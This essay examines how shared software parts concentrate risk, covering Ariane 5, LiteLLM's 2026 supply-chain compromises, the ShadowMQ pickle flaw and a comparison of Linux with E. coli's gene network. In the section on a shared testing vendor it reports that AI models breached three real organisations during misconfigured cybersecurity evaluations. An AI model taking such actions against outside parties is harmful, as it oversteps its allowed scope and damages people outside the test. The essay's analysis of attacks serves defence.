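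The 2011 and 2020 papers also draw their arrows in opposite directions, so the most heavily used packages have many incoming arrows in the first and many outgoing arrows in the second. Both found that the number of users per package roughly follows a power law, while the number of dependencies per package varies much less.

The earlier study found that modularity, relative to shuffled networks, peaked at the sixth release and then settled at a lower level, while the later study found that it kept rising. The direction of the links does not explain this one disagreement. The later study used the directed modularity score and averaged over the choices between equivalent packages, so it did not score quite the same networks.

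### How reliable a shared part has to be

Someone deciding whether to share a part needs to know how reliable it would have to be. In the earlier example of three features whose helpers each fail with probability 0.1, sharing one helper did not change the expected number of lost features. But losing all three features at once is often worse than losing them on different days, because users can work around one missing feature more easily than three.

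Suppose the loss grows with the square of the number of features lost, so that losing one costs 1, losing two costs 4 and losing all three costs 9. With three separate helpers that fail independently, the average loss is

$$0.243 \times 1 + 0.027 \times 4 + 0.001 \times 9 = 0.36.$$

A shared helper that fails with probability $q$ costs $9q$ on average. It matches the separate helpers at $q = 0.04$, so it has to fail at most 40 per cent as often as each of them. For $n$ features whose separate helpers each fail with probability $p$, the break-even point is

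$$q^* = \frac{p}{n} + \left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)p^2.$$

When failures are rare, the second term is tiny, and the shared part must fail only about $1/n$ as often as each part it replaces. With thirty features and the original $p$ of 0.1, it can fail no more than about 1.3 per cent of the time.

A shared helper doesn't have to be as reliable if the alternative is three copies of the same code. Suppose each copy still fails with probability 0.1, but there is a 0.05 chance that a bug they all inherited brings down all three. The average loss from the copies rises from 0.36 to about 0.62, and a shared helper breaks even at a failure probability of about 0.07. Shared bugs remove much of the benefit of separation, and somebody still has to fix each copy.

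Extra testing might make the shared helper reliable enough. Suppose each of the three separate helpers gets one round of testing, after which it fails with probability 0.1. A team that builds only one helper can give it all three rounds. To lower its failure probability from 0.1 to 0.04, each of the two extra rounds has to remove at least 37 per cent of the remaining failure probability. That is plausible for new code with many obvious bugs, but less so for code whose remaining bugs are rare and obscure.

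The calculation also assumes that a shared helper costs no more to write than a private one. *Overused Code Reuse* (Ignatchenko, 2011) repeats a rule of thumb that code written for reuse costs about three times as much as code written for a single purpose. If so, a shared helper with three users costs as much as three private ones, which leaves no money for extra testing. With thirty users, there would be plenty of money for testing, but the helper would have to be much more reliable.

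Sosa and colleagues found that programs with more hubs had fewer defects, which suggests that programmers do sometimes take this extra care. But they counted defects in whole programs, not how often each hub failed, so their finding cannot show whether a particular hub passes the break-even point. However much testing a part gets, the tests have to cover the conditions in which every user will run it.

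### Ariane 5

The Ariane 5 rocket reused software that had worked well on Ariane 4. On its first flight, on 4 June 1996, the rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds into the launch sequence. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the accident to the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's position and movement. The system's design, particularly its software, was practically the same as on Ariane 4.

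One part of that software aligned the system's sensors before lift-off and had no use afterwards. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds into the flight so that, if a countdown stopped in its last few seconds, the crew could restart the countdown without a new alignment, which took 45 minutes or more. This had been useful once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different preparation sequence and didn't need the feature, but the engineers kept it "for commonality reasons". The board presumed that they did not want to change software that worked well unless they had to.

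During flight, this code calculated a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity and converted it into a 16-bit integer, which cannot hold anything above 32,767. The engineers had identified seven variables that could cause an error in such conversions. They protected four and left three unprotected to limit the computer's workload, reasoning that those three were physically limited or had a large safety margin. The number stayed within its limit on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 followed a different path, on which horizontal velocity built up five times as fast, and the number became too large.

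The specification required the computer to shut down after any such error. That makes sense for a random hardware fault, because a backup can take over. But the backup unit ran the same software and had shut down for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. The main unit then sent diagnostic data, which the rocket's central computer read as flight data. The central computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened, and the rocket broke apart.

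Ground tests could have exposed the problem. The project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the system's specification, so nobody tested the equipment against it. In full-flight simulations, engineers replaced the real inertial units with software models, partly because they considered the units already fully qualified. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board saw a definite risk in assuming that earlier use on Ariane 4 had validated the units.

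Successful flights are evidence of how a part performs under the conditions of those flights. In the break-even calculation, $q$ was very low for this software on Ariane 4 but close to 1 on Ariane 5's trajectory. More testing on Ariane 4's trajectory would not have changed the value for Ariane 5.

New software would have had errors of its own, so the accident isn't a general argument for writing it. The board accepted reuse but asked engineers to check its assumptions. It recommended that they list what the code assumes about its inputs, state any restrictions on using the equipment, test with the new rocket's trajectory, and run no function in flight unless the flight needs it. According to ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996), the programme agreed to act on all of the recommendations.

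Ignatchenko compares the accident with the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine from 1982 that reused software from earlier models. The software had a bug that could activate the beam in the wrong position. Hardware interlocks on the earlier Therac-20 prevented this, so nobody noticed the bug. The Therac-25 lacked those interlocks and relied on software alone, and at least six patients received massive overdoses.

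## Shared software and suppliers beneath AI systems

Ariane 5's engineers chose the software they reused and could have tested it on the new trajectory. A company that builds a product on a language model has less control, because it also relies on parts its suppliers chose and on the tools those suppliers use to build and check their software. In 2026, attackers twice exploited this reliance to reach users of one popular library.

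### From a security scanner to Meta

LiteLLM is an open-source library that lets a program call more than 100 language models through one interface. Companies can also run it as a gateway, a server that forwards all their requests to models. Programmers downloaded it nearly 95 million times a month in the spring, according to TechInformed's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to compromised LiteLLM packages*. A gateway needs the access keys for every model it calls, so an attacker who breaks into the gateway may get many keys.

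The attack of March 2026 reached LiteLLM through Trivy, a program that scans other software for known security flaws. SOCRadar (2026) traces the attack to a single credential that its owners had replaced but not fully cancelled. On 19 March a group called TeamPCP published a malicious version of Trivy. The group attacked five software distribution services in the same campaign and, according to Trend Micro, did not single out AI companies.

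On 24 March, LiteLLM's build pipeline, the automated process that tests and publishes its releases, installed Trivy without specifying a version and got the malicious one. The scanner did not need the long-lived credentials for publishing releases, but it could read them and send them to the attackers because every step of the pipeline ran in the environment that held them (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026, *Security Townhall Updates*). The attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI, the Python package registry.

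Both versions collected passwords and access keys from the computers they were installed on. Because of a mistake by the attackers, the second version started so many copies of itself that it crashed a machine at FutureSearch, according to Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* (2026). FutureSearch's researchers then found the malicious code and reported it to PyPI, which blocked further downloads.

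LiteLLM puts the time online at about 40 minutes, but this is hard to reconcile with Integrity360's timeline, in which the first version appeared at 10:39 UTC and FutureSearch discovered the attack 69 minutes later, at 11:48. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) warns that anyone who installed or upgraded the library between 10:39 and 16:00 may be affected. A company that had not chosen LiteLLM could also be affected if another package it used had installed the library automatically.

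The best-documented victim is Mercor, a company that hires people to produce training data for AI developers. It confirmed a security incident tied to LiteLLM, and SANS Internet Storm Center (2026) lists it as the first organisation to acknowledge being a victim of the campaign. The size of the theft is much less certain. Lapsus$, a different hacking group, claimed to have taken about four terabytes of data, including 939 gigabytes of source code. Mercor's spokesperson had not responded to questions about these claims when The Record published *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM*.

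Meta then paused all its work with Mercor indefinitely, according to two unnamed sources in a WIRED report reproduced in AI News' *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After Data Breach Puts AI Industry* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic began their own investigations, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). All three companies had reason to worry even if they had never installed the malicious release, because a data supplier learns how its customers train their models. Meta's pause could limit what Mercor learned in future but could not recover anything the attackers already had.

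The fault had therefore travelled from a scanner to a library to a data supplier. It reached Meta through a business contract, which would not appear in any software dependency graph.

Estimates of the total damage are uncertain. The security company CloudSEK put the number of affected organisations at about 2,500, but this is a reconstructed estimate of exposure that CloudSEK says needs independent verification, according to SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026). SC Media also reports more than 430,000 affected build pipelines, whereas SOCRadar describes about 434,000 build files. These counts are not interchangeable, because one pipeline can produce many files.

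Another company, Hudson Rock, linked a 153-gigabyte archive of stolen data to 2,488 corporate domains, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year*. This is close to CloudSEK's figure, but the two figures are not independent if both companies worked from the same stolen data. A domain's presence in the archive also doesn't prove that anyone broke into the company that owns it.

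### The October release

LiteLLM tightened its release process after March, but on 21 October 2026 attackers published another malicious version by a different route. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the attack to 27 May, when somebody mistakenly put a configuration file in a public repository. The file contained the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents that propose code changes. The team quickly removed the file and listed the exposed keys for cancellation, but did not cancel the master key.

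The tool needed permission to propose changes on GitHub, where LiteLLM keeps its code. It used a token belonging to an owner of the company's GitHub organisation, although LiteLLM could have given it an account limited to that task. On 10 October an attacker used the master key to enter the tool and took the token, which gave full control of every repository. The attacker then used LiteLLM's build system to collect more credentials, including two engineers' tokens.

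The attacker first tried to redirect the release process through an ordinary code change, but could not get the necessary approval. The attacker then used the owner's token to switch off the restrictions, and made the process fetch its code from a lookalike repository whose name differed from the real one by a hyphen.

Publishing the result would normally have required an engineer to start the release and a special account, locked to a device in LiteLLM's office, to approve it. But the team had relaxed this rule earlier that week to send out bug fixes more often, so any engineer could start a release and any other could approve it. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another. Wang notes that somebody with an owner's token could have removed the rule anyway.

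The malicious version was on PyPI for an hour and 44 minutes. The company also distributes LiteLLM as Docker images, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run, and the malicious images stayed up for about two and a half hours. The team noticed the attack shortly before 13:00 UTC and had PyPI frozen by 13:23. The team didn't remove the images until 14:20 because it first had to wake the people who had access to them.

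Wiz, a cloud security company, counted about 49,000 downloads of the malicious version of LiteLLM. *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) traces the figure to public download data. The number of victims may be far lower, since an automated build can download the same package many times a day. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach by 26 October. Public confirmations surely undercount the victims, because Wiz saw attackers testing stolen cloud credentials within hours of the release.

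Early explanations of an attack are also unreliable. On the day of the attack, LiteLLM suspected that the attacker had exploited a recently patched flaw and had found the engineers' tokens in log files, and Help Net Security repeated this account. Two days later, LiteLLM published Wang's version as the authoritative account and said that parts of its earlier updates had been wrong or incomplete.

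### ShadowMQ: a flaw spread by copying

In both LiteLLM attacks, removing the malicious release from PyPI stopped new people from installing it there, but when programmers copy flawed code, nobody can withdraw the flaw from one central place. In November 2025, Oligo Security described a copied flaw in several inference servers, the programs that load a trained model and answer requests to it. It called the pattern ShadowMQ.

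The affected servers accepted messages over a network without checking who had sent them, then unpacked them with pickle, a Python tool that can run code contained in a message. Pickle is convenient for passing data between trusted parts of a program, but here it could let an outsider take control of a server.

Oligo Security found the flaw in Meta's Llama Stack in 2024 and then looked for it elsewhere. It found nearly identical code in servers from several other companies and open-source projects. The affected file in SGLang began with the words "Adapted from vLLM", a reference to another server. Modular's Max Server had borrowed from both vLLM and SGLang.

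| Server | Repair | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama Stack | Replaced pickle with a safer data format | October 2024 |
| vLLM | Made a new engine without the flaw the default | May 2025 |
| NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM | Added a check that messages are authentic | May 2025 |
| Modular's Max Server | Replaced pickle with another safer format | June 2025 |
| SGLang | Incomplete repair | As of November 2025 |
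| Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve | No repair | As of November 2025 |

SGLang had its own copy of the code, so an update to vLLM could not fix it. SGLang's maintainers had to learn of the flaw, recognise it in their code and write their own fix. They could not copy vLLM's solution, because vLLM had moved to a new engine instead of correcting the old code. He and colleagues found the same problem in many other open-source projects.

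Copying probably doesn't explain every case. All the affected servers used ZeroMQ, a messaging library whose Python version has a convenient function that receives a message and unpacks it with pickle. Two teams could have made the same mistake independently by choosing that function. Oligo Security's evidence of copying is strongest for SGLang, where the source is named in the file, and weaker for the link between Meta's code and the rest.

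Nobody knows how much damage ShadowMQ has done. Oligo Security demonstrated attacks on the NVIDIA and Modular servers and found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the public internet. Its scan detected ZeroMQ's standard greeting, which shows that a machine uses the library but not that it runs one of the flawed servers. Oligo says some of the connections clearly belonged to working inference servers but doesn't say how many. The long list of companies that use SGLang doesn't measure the damage either, because a server that outsiders can't reach is much harder to attack.

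### One testing vendor, several laboratories

AI developers also share service suppliers, including companies that test whether a model can carry out cyberattacks. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* (Ofonagoro, August 2026) links incidents at all three companies to one vendor, Irregular, but describes the connection as reported rather than confirmed.

On 30 July, Anthropic said that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). This supports the part of the story about faulty set-up in Anthropic's tests, but it does not establish that OpenAI's and Meta's tests had the same fault or that Irregular was responsible for it.

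The three incidents involving Irregular could have happened in several ways. Irregular might have given every customer the same test environment with the same faulty setting, which would make this a common-cause failure. It might instead have made a separate mistake for each customer, or the laboratories might have configured parts of the tests themselves. One correction to the shared environment would protect every customer in the first case, but in the other two each laboratory's tests would need a separate repair. Until the companies publish which setting failed in each test, the shared vendor is a good reason to look for a shared fault but not evidence of one.

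### Which safeguards would have helped

The other cases contain enough detail to test the usual safeguards. The table gives the likely effect of each safeguard if everything else had happened the same way.

| Safeguard | LiteLLM, March | LiteLLM, October | ShadowMQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinning exact versions | Would have kept the malicious scanner out | Protected users who stayed on an older version | Would have kept the flaw in place |
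| Separating release authority | Little effect, as the attackers uploaded directly to PyPI | Would have worked only if no single account could override it | No effect |
| Limiting credentials | Would have left the scanner nothing to publish with | Would have broken the chain at two points | No effect on copying |
| Waiting a day to update | Would have avoided both versions | Would have avoided the malicious version | Would have delayed repairs |
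| Keeping a component inventory | Would have made affected computers easier to find | The same | Useful only if it recorded copied code |

Limiting credentials would have been the most effective defence against both LiteLLM attacks. In the March attack, the attackers could not have used the scanner to release anything if it had run in an environment without publishing credentials. Cancelling one key in May would have closed the route taken in the October attack. Giving the internal tool a token that could only propose changes would also have closed it, because the attackers would not have become owners of every repository.

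But tight limits can slow an emergency response. In October the malicious Docker images stayed up nearly an hour longer than the PyPI release because few people could remove them. A company could avoid this by letting more people withdraw a release than publish one.

Splitting the authority to release software protects less than it appears to when the same people hold several kinds of power. Requiring two approvals protects against one stolen token if the tokens are independent. LiteLLM's tokens were not independent, because the attacker used the owner's token to collect the other two.

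Digital signatures have a similar weakness. After March, LiteLLM began signing its Docker images so that users could check where they came from. Signatures can expose a release uploaded from outside LiteLLM's pipeline with stolen credentials. But in October the pipeline itself built and signed the malicious version, so a valid signature proved only that the pipeline had produced it.

Sometimes a company can avoid a dependency. In May 2026, attackers published a malicious version of a package that the French AI developer Mistral provides for calling its models. LiteLLM was unaffected because it calls Mistral's service directly instead of using the package. Its programmers have to write and maintain some extra code, but they rely on one fewer supplier.

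### Pins, tags and inventories

The build instructions for LiteLLM's official Docker image pinned dependencies to exact versions, as a lock file does. This kept the malicious PyPI packages out of the image and protected people who ran it in March.

Many projects pin a component's version by its tag, a readable label such as "v1.2" that the component's owner can move to different code. In the attack on Trivy, TeamPCP redirected 75 of the 76 tags on one of Trivy's components, according to BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026). A project pinned to an old tag could therefore still get new, malicious code. Pinning by hash is safer because a hash is calculated from the code itself. If the code changes, the hash no longer matches and the installation fails.

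The October attack also affected people who thought they were being careful. For a while, the Docker tags "latest" and "main-stable" both pointed to the malicious image. The publisher could point "main-stable" to a different image at any time, so the tag offered no protection once an attacker controlled the publishing process.

A complete inventory of a system's components, often called a software bill of materials, can shorten the search for affected systems after one of these attacks, though it can't prevent the attack. The inventory has to include indirect dependencies and should keep a history. Build machines often exist for only a few minutes, so an inventory of what is running today can miss a machine that installed the malicious version in March and leaked its keys before shutting down. The scripts that LiteLLM published to help users therefore searched the logs of past builds.

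An ordinary software inventory would have been misleading about ShadowMQ, because it could list SGLang and vLLM as separate components with no dependency between them even though both contained the same flawed code. Someone would have to compare the files to find the connection.

### What a pin costs when a repair is urgent

After the March attack, LiteLLM advised users to pin version 1.82.6 or earlier until it had verified a later one. The next clean release, 1.83.0, came out by 30 March and also fixed security flaws unrelated to the attack, one of them critical. Dholakia and Jaffer (2026), in *Security Update*, urged affected users to upgrade, particularly if they used a certain login method. Users who stayed on the pinned version were protected from the poisoned releases but exposed to these flaws.

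Waiting a fixed time before each update is a compromise. After March, LiteLLM planned to adopt such a wait for the tools in its own pipeline. A rough calculation shows that the length of the wait matters a great deal.

Suppose a team installs the newest LiteLLM version once a day, at a random time. The malicious versions were on PyPI for about 40 minutes in March, by LiteLLM's account, and 104 minutes in October. That is 144 minutes in total, or a tenth of a day, so the team would expect 0.1 malicious installations over the year. If it always waited at least a day, it would expect none. But waiting also leaves the team exposed for longer whenever a release repairs a serious flaw. With $u$ urgent repairs a year, a wait of $d$ days and a chance $h$ per day that somebody exploits the flaw in the meantime, waiting reduces the expected number of break-ins if

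$$u \times d \times h < 0.1.$$

With four urgent repairs a year, waiting seven days is worthwhile only if $h$ is below about 0.4 per cent a day. Waiting one day is worthwhile if $h$ is as high as 2.5 per cent, and would have avoided the same malicious versions. A team whose automated builds fetch the newest version every half hour would have installed malicious code both times, so waiting would be worthwhile for it at values of $h$ twenty times as high. The calculation treats all break-ins as equally harmful and optimistically assumes that future attacks will be as brief as these two.

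Attackers who study repairs can raise $h$ quickly. A published repair shows where the flaw was, and LiteLLM (2026) argues that AI agents now let attackers turn this information into an attack before users have time to upgrade. In October, LiteLLM announced a private registry that would provide repairs for the most severe flaws before their public release. Recipients can upgrade sooner, but everyone else remains exposed until the public release and doesn't know it. The registry is also another distribution channel that LiteLLM has to protect.

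A sensible policy is therefore to wait by default before installing updates, with exceptions for urgent repairs after checking what changed. These exceptions need as much protection as routine updates. LiteLLM loosened its approval rule in October to deliver repairs faster.

Waiting to update also relies on other people updating first. FutureSearch discovered the March attack because the malicious version crashed one of its machines. If every user had waited a day, the code might have sat on PyPI for a day before anybody ran it, unless automated scanners had caught it sooner.

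Staged updates reduce this problem by sending a new version to a few machines before the rest. They work best against faults that are easy to see. Software that steals keys may appear to work normally, so a test on a few machines might not reveal the theft, though it would limit it to the keys on those machines.

Ordinary mistakes can be just as hard to see. In July 2026, a LiteLLM update stopped some users' requests from reusing stored text that the users had already paid a model to process. The answers were still correct, but the teams that reported the problem spent two to three times as much per day as usual. LiteLLM took six days to release a fix, so waiting one day before installing the update would not have helped.

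Another fault passed through LiteLLM's own release stages. In August a programmer began passing the gateway's record of failed requests through an existing helper function that hides credentials. The helper had worked correctly on its original inputs, but this record contained a link back to itself and roughly doubled in size with every retry. The test releases had the same fault, but it caused an outage only when a customer's model provider kept failing while a supporting database was unreachable, which happened in September.

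## The Linux kernel and a bacterium's gene network compared

LiteLLM's programmers can repair a shared function after it fails, but no engineer designed or repairs a bacterium's genes, which also rely on one another. *Comparing genomes to computer operating systems* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, 2010) compares the genes of *E. coli*, a gut bacterium, with the kernel of Linux, the core of an operating system that programmers have been rewriting since 1991. The claim that designed systems are more fragile than evolved ones is based on this study, which measured how the two systems share parts and how those parts change, but not how often either system fails.

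### Two maps of control

A function is a named piece of code that does one job, and it can call other functions to do parts of that job. A call graph has an arrow from each function to every function it calls. It is therefore a dependency graph, but more detailed than the map of Debian packages that Villegas and colleagues compared with gene networks.

A transcriptional regulatory network maps which genes control which others. A cell uses a gene by transcribing it (copying it into RNA) and usually then making a protein from the copy. Some of these proteins attach to the DNA near another gene and switch its transcription on or off. The network shows this as an arrow from the controlling gene to its target.

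Yan and colleagues sorted the parts of both networks into the same three classes. Master regulators control other parts but are not controlled by any, middle managers control some parts and are controlled by others, and workhorses are controlled by other parts but control none. If function A calls B and B calls C, then A is a master regulator, B a middle manager and C a workhorse.

### Top-heavy and bottom-heavy

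The two hierarchies have nearly opposite shapes. The percentages below come from lecture slides by the study's senior author, Gerstein (2009), in *Biological Network Analysis*.

| | *E. coli* | Linux |
|---|---|---|
| Parts in the map | 1,378 | 12,391 |
| Master regulators | 4.6% | 29.6% |
| Middle managers | 5.1% | 58.2% |
| Workhorses | 90.2% | 12.3% |
| Modules | 64 | 3,665 |
| Average overlap between modules | 4.3% | 80.7% |
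| Share of modules containing the average part | 3.5% | 8.4% |
| Share of modules containing the most widely shared part | 15.6% | 87.5% |

Almost 88 per cent of Linux functions are in the two upper levels, compared with just under 10 per cent of the bacterium's genes. Zimmer's *Linux Versus E. coli* (2010) gives less than 5 per cent for *E. coli*, but that figure fits only the master regulators. Live Science's *Life-Like Computers Would Crash Less, Study Shows* gives the correct figure, 10 per cent.

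Zimmer also describes the 1,378 as interactions, but it is almost certainly the number of genes. Each module has one master regulator, so there are 64 master regulators, which is 4.6 per cent of 1,378. The same check works for Linux, where 3,665 is 29.6 per cent of 12,391. In a related study, Gerstein's group counted 3,123 interactions for a similar number of *E. coli* genes.

Both networks have hubs, but in different places. The hubs in Linux are near the bottom and include printk, a function that many others call to record a message. The hubs in *E. coli* are regulators with many targets, such as the gene crp. A typical workhorse gene has only one or a few regulators.

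### How much the modules overlap

Yan and colleagues define a module as a master regulator together with everything it controls, directly or indirectly. Under this definition, unlike the usual one, a module's parts need not interact more with one another than with the rest of the system. Debian's packages, for example, could have a high modularity score and still form heavily overlapping modules under this definition if most of them ultimately need the same few basic libraries.

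Gerstein's slides define the overlap between two modules as the number of parts they share divided by the number of distinct parts in the two combined. In the earlier example of three features, the overlap is zero if each feature has its own helper. If all three share one helper, each module consists of a feature and that helper, so any two modules share one of three distinct parts, an overlap of 33 per cent. If they share nine helpers, the overlap is 9/11, or 82 per cent.

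It is unclear what the 80.7 per cent figure for Linux measures. It may be the proportion of modules that overlap, since Zimmer reports that four out of five do. Gerstein's label suggests instead that it is the average proportion of functions shared by a pair of modules, but this conflicts with another of his figures.

No function belongs to more than 87.5 per cent of the modules. The average overlap would be highest if 87.5 per cent of the modules were identical and the remaining 12.5 per cent were identical to one another. Two modules chosen at random would then match with probability 0.875² + 0.125² = 0.78 and otherwise share nothing, so the average could not reach 80.7 per cent. That figure may be the share of pairs that overlap at all, or an average that leaves some pairs out. Either way, Linux's modules overlap far more than the bacterium's.

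The gap is much smaller for random failures. The average function belongs to 8.4 per cent of the modules in Linux and the average gene to 3.5 per cent of those in *E. coli*, so a random failure would affect a little over twice the share of modules in Linux as in *E. coli*. The difference is greater in the worst case, when the most widely shared part fails. In Linux that function belongs to about 3,200 of the 3,665 modules, while in *E. coli* that gene belongs to ten of the 64. As on npm, the main danger is the loss of one of a few widely shared parts.

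### Which parts change

Yan and colleagues also compared how the two networks changed over time. They used 24 versions of Linux and the genomes of 200 distantly related bacteria, according to a *Science* summary that Russ (2010) reposted to a mailing list. They looked for persistent functions, which programmers had kept from release to release, and persistent genes, which many different bacteria still have. They then measured how quickly these changed.

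Rates of change are more usefully compared within each system than between them, because Linux was less than twenty years old and bacteria have been evolving for billions of years. In *E. coli*, the workhorses were the most persistent, and persistent genes changed slowly. In Linux, persistent functions occurred at all three levels, but most were master regulators or middle managers. Some persistent functions hardly changed, while others changed quickly, and the fast-changing ones tended to be more heavily reused.

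That tendency may be fairly weak. Gerstein's slides give a rank correlation of 0.25 without naming the two quantities, but they are most likely how connected a Linux function is and how fast it changes. With thousands of functions, a correlation of that size is very unlikely to be due to chance, but many heavily used functions could still rarely change. The history is also coarse because it covers only 24 versions, and several edits between two releases can look like one. *The Linux Kernel as a Case Study in Software Evolution*, by Israeli and Feitelson, used 810 versions released over 14 years.

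The evidence about the bacterium's hubs is harder to interpret. Yan and colleagues conclude in the abstract of *Comparing genomes to computer operating systems* that mutation and natural selection tightly constrain how hubs evolve. But the hubs in this network are regulators, whereas the most persistent genes are workhorses, and Zimmer reports that the higher-ranking genes have changed a great deal since they first appeared. Both accounts could be right if a few regulators with very many targets hardly change and those with fewer targets change often. The evidence that old workhorse genes change little is clearer than the evidence that hubs do.

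### From cheap reuse to fragility

Yan and colleagues explain these differences by how the two systems developed. Their argument has five steps, which combine measurements with inferences.

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| Programmers reuse functions because writing new ones costs more | General knowledge of how programmers work |
| Reuse makes Linux's modules overlap | Measured overlap, inferred cause |
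| A fault in a widely shared function therefore disrupts many modules | Inference from the call graph |
| Programmers keep this bearable by constantly repairing such functions | Measured rate of change, inferred purpose |
| Bacteria have no programmers, so selection favours separate modules | Measured separation, inferred cause |

The claim about fragility depends on the third step, which the researchers did not test directly. They could have done so by disabling functions and genes one at a time and recording how often the rest of each system kept working. Live Science reports that mistakes in heavily used Linux routines have caused crashes, but it gives no number and doesn't compare these mistakes with mistakes elsewhere in the code.

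In *Software mutational robustness*, Schulte, Fry and colleagues (2013) later ran a test of this kind on software, changing program code at random and using test cases to check whether the programs still behaved the same way. They found "surprising robustness", although people often think of software as brittle. This is a reason to be cautious about inferring fragility from a map of connections, though it doesn't show that Linux is as robust as a bacterium.

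The fourth step has a different weakness because programmers edit code for many reasons. In Yale University's *Scientists Explain Why Computers Crash But We Don't*, Gerstein compares Linux to a city where engineers concentrate on the busiest streets. Those engineers might be widening the streets rather than repairing them, and a programmer may likewise rewrite a busy function to make it faster or add a feature. Gerstein also warns that even a simple update to a generic routine can be very disruptive, so frequent rewriting could cause some failures as well as prevent others. The rate of change alone cannot show which effect is larger.

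The argument also conflates two kinds of protection, redundancy and separation between modules. Gerstein told Live Science that biological systems have "much more redundancy with less reuse". Redundancy means having a spare that can take over, but the overlap figures measure only how separate the modules are. If a gene has no substitute, losing it stops the job it does, even if every other module is unharmed.

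Yan told Live Science that engineers could build operating systems with more separate components, though these would be somewhat less cost-effective. As in the break-even calculation for shared helpers, whether the extra code would be worthwhile depends on failure rates, and the study gives none for Linux.

### Control is different from need

A more basic problem is that the arrows in the two maps mean different things. An arrow in the call graph shows that one function uses another. An arrow in the gene network shows that one gene helps switch another on or off. It doesn't show which of the cell's processes need the protein the second gene makes.

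Zimmer says the oldest workhorse genes do jobs such as building new pieces of DNA. A bacterium has to copy its DNA whenever it divides, so these genes serve the whole cell, much as a basic function serves the whole kernel. But if only one regulator controlled them, they would belong to one module and look highly specialised. A map of which processes need which proteins could show far more sharing in *E. coli* than the regulatory map does.

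This difference in meaning probably also explains part of the difference in shape. Any function can call another, but a gene can control others only if its product regulates them, and most proteins do other things. The regulatory network would therefore contain many workhorses and few managers even if evolution had not favoured separate modules.

Failures also spread in opposite directions in the two networks. When a Linux function fails, the failure spreads up to the functions that call it. When a regulator in *E. coli* fails, the genes below it may not switch on when the cell needs them. The average module contains about 48 genes (3.5 per cent of 1,378), so losing one master regulator could disturb dozens of genes. The figures for shared parts do not measure this risk, because they count the master regulators above each gene, not the genes below each regulator.

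The arrows also don't show how much each link matters. A function that calls printk only to report an error may run for years without calling it. Genes can combine several signals, and *The regulatory genome and the computer* describes how control regions in animal DNA do this with the same AND, OR and NOT operations as electronic computers. The map has two arrows leading to a gene whether the gene needs both regulators or either one can switch it on. Losing one regulator keeps the gene off if it needs both, but the cell may manage without one if either is enough.

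### Gaps in both maps

*E. coli* has about 4,300 genes, so the map covers roughly a third of them. It may also lack some links between the genes it covers. An undiscovered link from one module to a gene in another would increase the overlap, so the bacterium's modules are probably less separate than they look.

The Linux call graph is also incomplete. Programs sometimes use function pointers, which let them choose which function to call while running. Shape of Code's *number of calls to from functions vs function length* (2026) notes that calls through pointers are uncommon in source code but can be very common when a program runs. A call graph drawn from the source can easily miss them. A function that other code reaches only through pointers then appears to have no callers and counts as a master regulator. This could make the kernel look more top-heavy than it is, although including the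 missing calls would also increase the overlap between modules.

The map may not cover the whole kernel either. Zimmer puts Linux at more than 12 million lines of code in 2010. If the map's 12,391 functions contained all of that code, they would average nearly 1,000 lines each, which is implausibly long. Shape of Code counted 259,939 functions in the kernel in January 2026, about 21 times as many, though some of the difference must come from growth since 2010.

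### Whether complex organisms resemble Linux

Even perfect maps of one kernel and one microbe could not show how designed and evolved systems differ in general. Researchers can use larger samples for some questions. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Researchers Find Surprising Similarities Between Genetic and Computer Codes* describes a comparison of how often components survive in bacterial genomes and in operating systems on Linux computers. The comparison found similarities, but how often components survive does not show how much modules overlap.

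Zimmer asks whether the gene networks of more complex organisms would look more like Linux. Humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, many of which control other genes. A typical human gene has many switches that must all be set correctly before the cell makes its protein. He thinks a full map of the human network might be more top-heavy than the bacterium's, with more overlapping modules. If so, heavy sharing would not be unique to designed systems, and *E. coli* would be a poor guide to evolved ones.

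Some early evidence in Gerstein's lecture supports Zimmer's guess. In a comparison of several species, regulators in the more complex ones shared more of their targets with other regulators. But the maps from another study in the lecture show no steady increase in regulators per target gene, with averages of 2.2 in *E. coli*, 2.9 in yeast and 2.3 in humans. The human map covers only 3,032 target genes, and if Zimmer is right that a typical human gene has many switches, the map probably lacks most of those genes' regulators too.

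## Whether design or evolution explains the difference in fragility

Yan and colleagues attributed the difference between Linux and *E. coli* to the systems' origins. Other researchers think origin matters less. Some think programmers build software much as evolution builds cells. Others think a system's structure depends mainly on its task, the disturbances it has already been exposed to, or the resources a connection requires.

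### Programmers as tinkerers

In 1977 the biologist François Jacob compared evolution to a tinkerer. Evolution has no foresight and has to work with the parts that exist, whereas an engineer knows the goal in advance and can throw out old components. Solé and Valverde (2019), in *Evolving complexity*, argue that programmers tinker too. A large program outgrows any one person's understanding, so programmers often write a new component by copying and editing an old one that they know works.

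Solé and Valverde use a model by Krapivsky and Redner that grows a dependency graph in this way, one file at a time:

1. A programmer picks $m$ existing files at random to copy from.
2. The new file gets a link to each of them with probability $p$.
3. It also inherits each of their links with probability $q$, since copied code still needs what the original needed. The programmer edits out the rest.

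If the graph has $n$ files and $L$ links, the average file depends on $L/n$ others, and each new file adds an average of

$$\frac{dL}{dn} = mp + mq\,\frac{L}{n}$$

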